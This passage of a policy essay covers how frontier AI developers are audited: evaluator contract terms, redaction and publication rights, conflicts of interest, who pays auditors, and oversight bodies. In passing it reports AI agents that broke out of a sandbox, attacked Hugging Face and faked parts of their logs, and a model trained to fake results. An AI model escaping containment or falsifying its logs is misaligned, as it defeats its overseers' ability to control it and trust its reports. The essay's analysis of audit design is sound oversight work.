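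The right to describe such limits has to apply during the audit as well as in the final report. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as an essential part of the agreement. Meinke's complaint became public while OpenAI could still widen the access, whereas a footnote in a report next spring would have come too late to change anything.

### Conversations with staff

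Employees often know about a concealed test long before an auditor finds it. OpenAI has a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

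The employee most likely to reveal concealment is one who approaches the auditor uninvited, and under this rule that employee loses anonymity first. A developer has a reason to know who is discussing what, since an enthusiastic engineer can give away a training method in casual conversation. It could address that concern by telling all staff which few subjects are forbidden and letting them talk freely about everything else.

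Another clause bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and a careful auditor would look for a document anyway. But suppose an engineer at Birch tells the auditor that managers dropped the log test because three rivals had promised to drop it too. The proof is in the messages of 9 March, and an auditor without access to internal messages can't establish the finding independently. Birch is very unlikely to attest to it. The auditor can publish the refusal, but saying that Birch declined to confirm a remark about the log test would point to the few people who knew about the test, so the engineer may be safest if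 the auditor writes nothing.

A fairer clause would let auditors publish what staff told them, labelled as testimony, once two people had independently said the same thing. Birch could add a reply but couldn't delete the passage.

### Redaction

Almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public, which is why outsiders need the auditor. A developer with the right to redact non-public information can therefore redact nearly the whole report, and readers have to rely on its restraint. OpenAI had this right in the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic had it in METR's autumn study.

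Apollo's terms are better in one respect, which is that OpenAI may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Amodei's proposal has the same limit. OpenAI may still ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. A closed list of grounds is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on the company's motive, because nearly every embarrassing paragraph contains some confidential detail that the company could cite. The Forum's signatories would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

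It also matters who makes the final decision on redactions, and secondary accounts of this are unreliable. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI "may remove" confidential information from Apollo's report, while Apollo and Transluce both wrote that OpenAI may "request" redactions, which suggests that an evaluator can refuse. However, Transluce's disagreements with OpenAI go first to a contact at the company, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management, and Transluce can approach it directly, but nobody outside OpenAI's own structure decides the dispute.

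A contract could instead name an arbitrator whom both sides trust with secrets, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser. The report would then include a log of every deletion. For Birch, part of it might look like this:

| Deleted passage | Birch's reason | Hidden until | Does a conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that made the model switch off the log | Security | 1 March 2027 | No |
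| Size of the February training run | Trade secret | 1 October 2027 | No |
| Email of 9 March about what to publish | Trade secret | Restored by the arbitrator | Yes |

The audit would otherwise have failed in the case in the third row. The arbitrator can see in a minute that the email discusses what to tell the public and reveals nothing about how to build a model, but a reader who had only the edited report could not see that.

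### Publication

A restriction on publication can hide more than redaction does, because it can cover a whole subject. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee. This is a serious gap, since both the attack on Hugging Face and METR's spring finding about rogue deployments involved unreleased models. Under such a rule, Birch could keep a failure unpublished for as long as it kept the model in-house. An expiry date would help by letting the auditor publish after six months, even if the developer had not released the model.

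Evaluators worked under a range of publication terms even before anybody talked of embedding them. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, asked developers which ones they used. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists the options in this order:

1. Evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model is out.
2. Evaluators publish after the company has reviewed the report and possibly redacted it.
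3. The company commits in advance to reprint an independently written report in its own documentation, without redactions.
4. The company reviews the report and publishes it itself.

Apollo and Transluce have versions of the second arrangement. The third may be better for readers, even though the company does the publishing, because the company gives up its veto before it knows the result. A developer that agrees to this while it still expects a good report will find it awkward to back out after a bad one.

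*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers have long allowed this, commonly giving software makers 90 days to repair a flaw. The delay makes sense if an attacker could use the finding, but much less sense if the finding is about the past, because Birch can't undo leaving out a test. The contract should limit the delay to exploitable flaws and count it from when the auditor first reports the flaw to the company. The auditor should also publish the original finding together with the repair. Otherwise a developer can fix the problem and then argue that the finding is out of date.

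An auditor who finds evidence that several developers have agreed to conceal something must be free to take it to a regulator without asking first, despite any restriction on publication. Such evidence is confidential information belonging to all of those developers, so an ordinary confidentiality clause would protect their agreement.

### Trade secrets and evaluators who work for rivals

The developers fear that embedded staff could take proprietary information to a competitor, according to Reuters, and both companies are heading for stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars or more. Their worry is reasonable. A technique that cuts training costs by a tenth is worth a great deal of money, and a researcher can leave with it memorized. Locked rooms and company laptops, which OpenAI provides for Transluce, can't prevent that.

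Secrets and risks are also hard to separate. If a reward in training taught a model to fake its results, an auditor can't explain the danger well without explaining the reward. One person who knows about past dealings with developers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Sometimes the auditor can describe the flaw in general terms in the report and put the training details in a sealed annex for a regulator. In other cases those details are themselves the finding, and somebody has to decide whether the public's need to know outweighs the commercial loss.

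The negotiators had discussed two remedies by October. One was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. An observer can stop people from copying files, but few engineers will talk about a concealed test with a colleague from headquarters in the room. It would be better to let observers monitor computer use but not attend interviews.

The other was to stop evaluators who are embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Applied to individuals, this does little harm. A researcher could spend four months at OpenAI, wait a few months, and then go to Anthropic. OpenAI's protocols already include cool-off periods. Applied to whole organisations, it would help any group of companies keep a shared secret. METR has a team inside Anthropic and plans to work at OpenAI, so it is one of very few organisations that could notice both companies dropping the same test.

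Large accounting firms that audit competing banks keep their audit teams apart. An evaluation group could do the same for competing AI developers and let its teams share only a grid showing which tests are missing, like the one separate auditors could send to a regulator.

### Conflicts of interest and early endings

Auditors can also lose their independence by hoping for something. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it, and Apollo refuses side grants and investments from companies whose models it expects to evaluate. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. (Who should pay is a larger question.)

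OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down, according to Mowshowitz, who cites a report in The Information. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor whose client might buy it has a reason to be agreeable. A contract can rule out takeover talks and job offers during an assessment and for a year afterwards. The limit on job offers is useful because researchers who evaluate a developer may well hope to work there one day. American law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year.

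A developer can also influence an audit before it starts. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds for refusing someone, but the refusal should still be in writing and appear in the report. Otherwise, a developer could quietly exclude the only person who knows where to look.

The termination clause deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose 20 developers accept audits that let them withdraw without public notice, as METR's spring pilot did. The auditors find something bad at five, and all five withdraw. The public sees only 15 reassuring reports. If the auditors had announced all 20 contracts at signing, the public would also know that five audits had produced no report. An honest developer loses almost nothing by announcing the audit at the start. The contract should also let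 the auditor state who ended the audit and publish whatever it had already established.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Goyal and colleagues describe as the only external one, shows how such terms work together. Three researchers worked for six days on seven agreed questions, which comes to about two and a half person-days per question.

Fixing the questions in advance lets a company prepare the right files and keeps a short visit from sprawling. But investigating an accident raises new questions. Investigators who learned that the agents had faked parts of their logs would next want to know whether logs from unrelated runs also contained fakes, and with a fixed list they would have to negotiate to add that question.

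The researchers couldn't query the main model, so they could read what it had done but couldn't put it back in the same situation to see whether it would do it again, or change one detail to find out why. OpenAI may have had a security reason for this restriction, since the model had just broken out of its sandbox, but the company could have run the researchers' prompts for them on an isolated machine.

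The published findings were unflattering, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't use its right of redaction to hide the worst ones. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attack was already public and a bland report would not have been credible. A developer whose agents had not attacked anyone outside the company would have been under much less pressure to let auditors publish bad findings.

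When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an air accident, the manufacturer sends engineers to help and may propose findings, but the Board chooses the questions and writes the conclusions. No AI developer has yet accepted a similar arrangement for an incident of its own.

### Terms that should lower a reader's confidence

A report on an audit should print its contract terms near the front. These ones should make a reader more doubtful of a reassuring conclusion, roughly in order of importance:

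- The developer could stop publication altogether, or end the audit without anyone announcing it.
- The developer could redact any "non-public" information, with no list of grounds and no outside arbitrator.
- The auditor could not publish results about unreleased models.
- The developer chose the models, files or questions, and the auditor could not add to them.
- The auditor could speak only to approved staff, or had to report employees who made contact.
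- The auditor could not reveal which requests the developer had refused.
- The auditor hoped for further work, investment or jobs from the developer.

A damaging finding that survives all these restrictions deserves more confidence, because the developer had several chances to remove it.

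## Deciding who selects and pays the auditor

Good contract terms help little if Birch can pick the auditor least likely to use them. Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Factory inspections and audits of company accounts usually work this way, and so do paid AI evaluations.

### Why auditors please their clients

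Suppose an audit firm is worth $6 million, of which $1 million is the profit it expects from Birch over the next five years. The firm discovers that Birch left the log test out of its safety report. If it publishes this, Birch will hire another auditor, and the firm will be worth $5 million. If it keeps quiet, it keeps Birch but risks losing all $6 million if the omission is discovered. If that risk is 10%, the firm's expected value from keeping quiet is 0.9 × $6 million, or $5.4 million, which is more than it would have after publishing. If the risk is 20%, the expected value falls to $4.8 million, and the firm does better by publishing.

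The system can fail even if no auditor makes this calculation. Ten honest auditors will differ in how strict they are, and if every developer hires one of the two most lenient, the other eight will have to relax their standards or go out of business. Some psychologists also doubt that people can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Birch might also pay for silence. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole analysed an organisation with a principal, an agent who works for the principal, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the agent's job is easier than the agent claims. The supervisor can't forge this proof but can hide it, and the agent may pay for that. To prevent this, the principal has to make an honest report worth more to the supervisor than the agent would pay to suppress it, or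 reduce what the agent would lose if the proof were reported.

In an AI audit, the public is the principal, the developer is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. With a 20% risk of exposure, honesty leaves Birch's auditor only $200,000 better off than silence. If reporting the missing test would cost Birch $50 million in sales, Birch can easily offer the auditor more than $200,000 to stay silent. The offer could be cash, a consulting contract, a job for the lead auditor or early access to the next model.

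### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions in three seasons each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

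Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

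The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and used all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the plants did not contribute.
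3. Engineering colleges made back-checks, which are second, independent inspections of part of an auditor's work. They repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

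Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants didn't know that the colleges might do this. The table compares the two groups. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checkers put there | 19% | 14% |
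| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the back-checkers found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

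About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they thought those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, which sometimes included cutting off their electricity.

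Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There is a little more evidence on paying auditors for accuracy, which started a year after the other parts. Reported pollution under the new rules then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, but something else may have changed at the same time. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency to attract its next client. A randomly assigned auditor might not take the measurements if the fee was too low to cover them.

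### What carries over to a few giant developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The most obvious difference with frontier AI is the number of auditors. The two regions they studied had about 40 audit firms, while Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI.

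Random assignment does less to keep auditors independent in such a small field. If five organisations are qualified to audit Birch, one may share an investor with a rival of Birch's and another may know nothing about biological weapons, which leaves three for the draw. Birch will deal with all of them again within a few years, and they will know how it treats auditors who cause trouble.

A long, fixed term that Birch can't end or renew would probably help more than the draw. An auditor appointed for four years has no contract to lose and enough time to learn where things are. Rotation is a weaker remedy if the client still chooses the next auditor. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its auditors falsified readings anyway. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for mandatory rotation of accountants, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes–Oxley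 Act of 2002.

Back-checks are easier for AI than for factories in one way. Emissions change from day to day, so the colleges had to visit soon after the auditor, but a hash can show months later that Birch's February transcripts are unaltered. However, many conclusions in an AI audit are judgements, which are harder to back-check than a pollution reading. A second team can rerun the log test or read another 299 transcripts, but it can't settle whether Birch has a good safety culture.

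Suppose an audit of Birch reaches 30 checkable conclusions, and a second team rechecks six of them at random. If the auditor has doctored five, the second team has a 70% chance of finding at least one, but if the auditor has doctored only one, the chance is 20%. The second team should therefore always recheck the most important conclusions and select randomly from the rest. Government institutes could fill the role of the engineering colleges if they don't compete for audits. They would need the same access as the auditor, though, and developers are likely to object to admitting another team.

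Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. With five auditors, the least accurate quarter is roughly one organisation. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the second team, they could also collect it when both had missed what Birch was hiding. A pool could instead pay a bonus for each serious finding that the second team confirms. The rules would have to define "serious" in advance, or auditors would spend their time looking for trivial faults.

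The balance of power is different too. Gujarat's plants were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million invested, and the regulator could shut them down. A frontier developer is many times larger than its auditor and could hire away half the auditor's team. Honest reports made the plants cleaner because polluting had become expensive, so a developer with little to fear from a bad report has less reason to change.

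### Evidence from credit ratings

The market for bond ratings looks more like frontier AI, because a few agencies rate very large companies. Most agencies charge the company that issues the bond, but some charge investors. Günter Strobl and Han Xia (2011) compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, the gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

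That pattern is better evidence than a gap alone, which could just mean that the agencies use different methods. But it comes from observing a market rather than from an experiment. Investors also have a stake in how bonds are rated, since a fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds can benefit from a generous rating.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with rating agencies under which issuers still paid for ratings but had to pay upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee over a bad result, but the issuer can still hire a different agency next time.

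### Six ways to pay for audits

At the start of 2026, donors and developers paid for most AI assessments. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none because there is little evidence about how well they work. Each alternative gives somebody a way to influence the auditor.

| Source of money | Why the payer might want the truth | Who could capture the auditor |
|---|---|---|
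| Client fees | A credible report reassures customers | The developer, by hiring somebody else next time |
| Levy in a common pool | The pool's managers can answer to the public | Whoever appoints the managers |
| Government budget | Voters will blame the government for a disaster | Ministers who want investment, and lobbyists |
| Insurers | They pay the claims | Developers, if insurers compete for their premiums |
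| Large customers | They depend on the product | Customers who want discounts or own shares in the developer |
| Philanthropy | Donors care about the cause | Donors with money in AI companies or strong views about them |

There is a reasonable case for auditors charging their clients. Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay fair market value, arguing that evaluators deserve compensation and that better mechanisms may have to wait until the field matures. It refuses work in which payment depends on the outcome. This removes the most direct financial pressure on its findings, but a client may still be free not to hire it again.

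If the government funds the auditor, the developer no longer pays it, but officials may still want to please the industry. In September 2026 a White House official told Curi that AI companies had the most expertise and should reach a consensus on what they wanted, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds." An institute that answered to that official might not look for concealment. A budget fixed for several years and a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss would give it some protection.

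Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they profit from measuring risk accurately. But an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above its policy limit. If Birch's policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer pays the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $20 billion. Insurers also have little reason to share what they learn. Birch and Dogwood told their insurers about the failed log test, but the public did not hear about it.

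Large customers are tempted to let each other pay for an audit. Suppose a $1 million audit of Birch is worth $20,000 to each of 200 companies. Together they would gain $4 million, but no single company has a reason to pay. If they form a buyers' group, they will probably focus more on whether the model is safe for their own work than on dangers to everyone else.

Elon Musk has suggested a cheaper approach, in which American and Chinese developers would review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to go easy on each other, because a developer that writes a harsh report can expect one in return. The approach is also poorly suited to exposing coordinated opacity, because it would give the members of a possible pact control of each other's audits.

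The same problem would arise if developers ran the common pool through an industry body like the one behind the carmakers' recycling cartel. A pool protects the public only if someone independent of the developers controls both the money and the choice of auditor. If the pool pays but Birch still chooses the auditor, auditors will keep competing for Birch's favor.

### What a small levy would raise

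Money is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. A 0.1% levy would have raised $17 million that quarter, or $68 million over a year if revenue stayed the same.

The UK AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public evaluators in the world, receives £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. A levy of a thousandth on one developer would raise roughly three quarters of that. At $1 million per audit, the levy would pay for 68 AAL-2 audits a year, far more than existing specialists could carry out, so in the early years a pool might do best to spend much of its income on training auditors. It should also set aside money for back-checks, which at Gujarat's rate might cost very roughly $8 million for every $40 million of audits.

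Under a levy on revenue, a developer that trains an enormous model with investors' money but has no sales would pay nothing, so the law should add a minimum charge based on computing power. Revenue can also fall just when a company is tempted to cut corners. A reserve equal to a year's audit spending would keep the audits funded.

Payment has to be compulsory. If one developer supplies half of a voluntary pool, the managers will take its threat to leave more seriously than any complaint about an audit. Large contributors also should not get board seats in return for their money.

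### Evaluators' ties to the companies they check

A developer can still choose its auditor even if someone else pays. Anthropic picked METR, the security group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and own no equity in the company they evaluate. By the end of the year, critics were asking whether these conditions were enough.

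*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published September's conditions for embedded evaluators. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its funders often treat advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The head of one Forum member, Guidelight, advised OpenAI and later worked for a charity in this network. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining the same arrangement with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies.

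The evaluator Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing. By November 2026 Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them. Transluce excludes anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

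Transluce deserves credit for publishing those percentages, but they are concerning. If the donors' wealth is in Anthropic shares, a report that damages Anthropic also reduces the wealth of the people who provide nearly a third of Transluce's income. The Forum's minimum conditions don't prevent this, because the gifts come from individuals and don't depend on the findings.

METR has a stricter policy. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. It used to be open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes. Barnes conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

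Developers still give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models for evaluations and research. They also decide whether METR gets access at all. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep access to future models. A charity that takes no money from Anthropic can still fear losing access to its models, and only a legal right of access would remove that fear.

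Personal ties are harder to regulate than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Curi reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

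The Forum's standard, AEF-1, misses several such conflicts. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) points out that the AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently did or soon might. During METR's autumn study at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the correct answer on the form was still "No". Scientific journals look further back. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

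AEF-1 also bars financial control by the audited developer but does not expressly bar control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and a rule excluding everyone with a former colleague at OpenAI would leave very few people able to do the work. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Its test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

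The critics have documented ties, but they haven't shown that these changed a finding. It is also unclear which way any bias would run, since staff who hope to work at Anthropic may judge it leniently, while donors who fear a catastrophe may prefer alarming results. Bak-Coleman replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public has to be able to trust it. Back-checks would also help if the second team came from outside the network, such as from a national laboratory or a university department with no grants from the same donors. If the second team repeatedly disagreed in one direction, that would be evidence of bias. If it agreed, that would defend the auditors better than disclosing their donors would.

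Medical panels sometimes need the knowledge of experts who have conflicts of interest. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panel members with relevant industry ties join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, an engineer who left Birch last year could show the auditors where the company keeps its test logs, but someone else would write the conclusion.

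## Setting up a body to license and discipline auditors

Conflict-of-interest rules for auditors need an oversight body to enforce them. If Birch's auditor skips the February test records to keep its client happy, the body can reopen the audit, publish what it finds and bar the firm from further work. Without such a body, Birch's customers have to judge the auditor themselves, and they know no more about the auditor's work than about Birch's.

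The United States has no such body for frontier AI. The main designs differ in who holds four powers.

| Design | Who appoints the people in charge | Who writes the standards | Who inspects | Who can revoke a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit regulator, as for American accountants | A government commission | The regulator, with the commission's approval | The regulator inspects auditors | The regulator, subject to appeal |
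| Self-regulatory body, as for American brokers | Member firms elect some governors; others come from outside the industry | The body, with a government commission's approval | The body inspects its own members | The body, subject to appeal |
| Competing private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary appoints the licensing official | The official sets minimum requirements; each verifier proposes its own methods | Verifiers inspect developers; the official can order repeat assessments | The official |
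| Direct government testing | The government | The testing agency | The agency tests models itself | Nobody, as there are no private auditors to license |

### What accountants got after Enron

Until 2002, large American accounting firms reviewed each other's quality controls. Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded Enron documents in the autumn of 2001. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Andersen released a favourable review of its controls by its competitor Deloitte.

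The Sarbanes–Oxley Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals. Exactly two members must be current or former certified accountants, so the profession is represented but cannot hold a majority. Every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

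Inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Investors reading those opinions would not have known that anything was wrong. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

It is harder to show that inspection makes auditors better. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them with auditors in countries that refused. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that refuse inspection may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

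An AI version of the PCAOB should differ from the original in at least two ways. When PCAOB inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the criticism stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. This encourages repairs, but it would let an AI auditor hide a habit of overlooking missing tests from everyone who had relied on its reports. The board also has to protect its own confidential information. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million over misconduct that included staff, some of whom had come from the PCAOB, using stolen lists of the audits it planned to inspect. In a field as small as AI evaluation, inspectors will constantly be tempted by jobs at the firms they inspect, so a waiting period before they can take those jobs matters more than in accounting.

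The PCAOB's independence is also weakly protected. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down its members' strong protection against dismissal, so the SEC can remove them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the board into the SEC. The plan failed because it broke the Senate's budget rules, but the SEC removed the chair that summer and replaced most of the other members in early 2026. An AI regulator built on the same model could likewise have its members dismissed or be absorbed into another agency.

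### A regulator run by the companies it regulates

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different model, an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most American brokers have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them and can expel them, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the essay led Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a body that would test advanced models before release. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* also places the talks before Amodei's September appeal for cooperation. It is not public who would sit on the board or whether the body could stop a release.

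An industry body modelled on FINRA can draw on developers' knowledge of which tests are out of date, revise its list of tests in weeks, and pay higher salaries than a ministry can. But FINRA regulates brokers and does not license their auditors. If an AI version both regulated developers and licensed their auditors, developers would help to decide which of their own auditors kept their licences. A developer could then use a complaint about methods as a pretext to get a strict auditor's licence revoked.

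FINRA's history shows what else can go wrong. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), supervised the dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. After newspapers covered the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares abruptly began using odd eighths.

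The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had seen signs of the practice for years without investigating properly, and that dealers had too much influence over it. Dealers had also harassed competitors who offered better prices. The NASD had to give outsiders more power and spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. To settle a separate Justice Department case, 24 firms admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to record some of their traders' calls and have somebody listen to a random sample.

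An AI standards body could protect companies' shared silence even more effectively. Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood all sit on its testing committee. Their representatives agree that the log test is "immature" and leave it off the standard list. Each company can then omit the result and truthfully claim that it follows the industry standard. The companies no longer need a secret promise, and an auditor who checks compliance with the list will find nothing missing. The carmakers' trade association did something similar when it turned an agreement to keep quiet about recycling into guidelines.

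Public minutes would make it riskier for companies to use the body's meetings to agree on what to conceal. Nobody outside the carmakers' association read its minutes for years, but an AI body could publish its own within a month, removing only exploitable technical details. Members might talk in the corridor instead, so the body's rules should forbid them to discuss outside minuted sessions what they will publish. An email about such a conversation would then be evidence of a breach, whatever the companies had agreed.

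Outsiders should also hold most of the seats on both the board and the technical committees, since a committee would be the one to drop the log test. They need their own technical staff, because outsiders who see only developers' summaries will probably vote with the developers.

Any change to the rules should need approval from a government agency, which would first publish the proposal and give people time to object. If the committee wanted to drop the log test, it would have to explain why in public, and a dissenting member could add what the test had revealed. The agency may still approve a bad rule out of laziness or sympathy, but the companies could no longer drop the test quietly. The agency should also insist that the standard list is a minimum and that no member may complain when another publishes more. Competition law already forbids some such complaints, but a member could prove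 a breach of an explicit rule much more easily.

Even a well-run body needs a way to make developers act on its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Bogen's examples include a duty to fix deficiencies and channels for telling outsiders about failed safety checks. If the four companies controlled those channels, outsiders might never learn of a failed log test.

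### Private verifiers with a government licence

Another approach is to license several private verifiers and let them compete. Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set the goals, and private firms would find ways to meet them. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license the verifiers. Developers could have chosen to get certified in return for some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Because they could still have picked the most lenient verifier, the strictness of the audits would have depended on which verifiers the attorney general licensed.

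The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and two layers of outside checks for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
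| Who checks | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | A verifier licensed by the under secretary, in addition to the third party |
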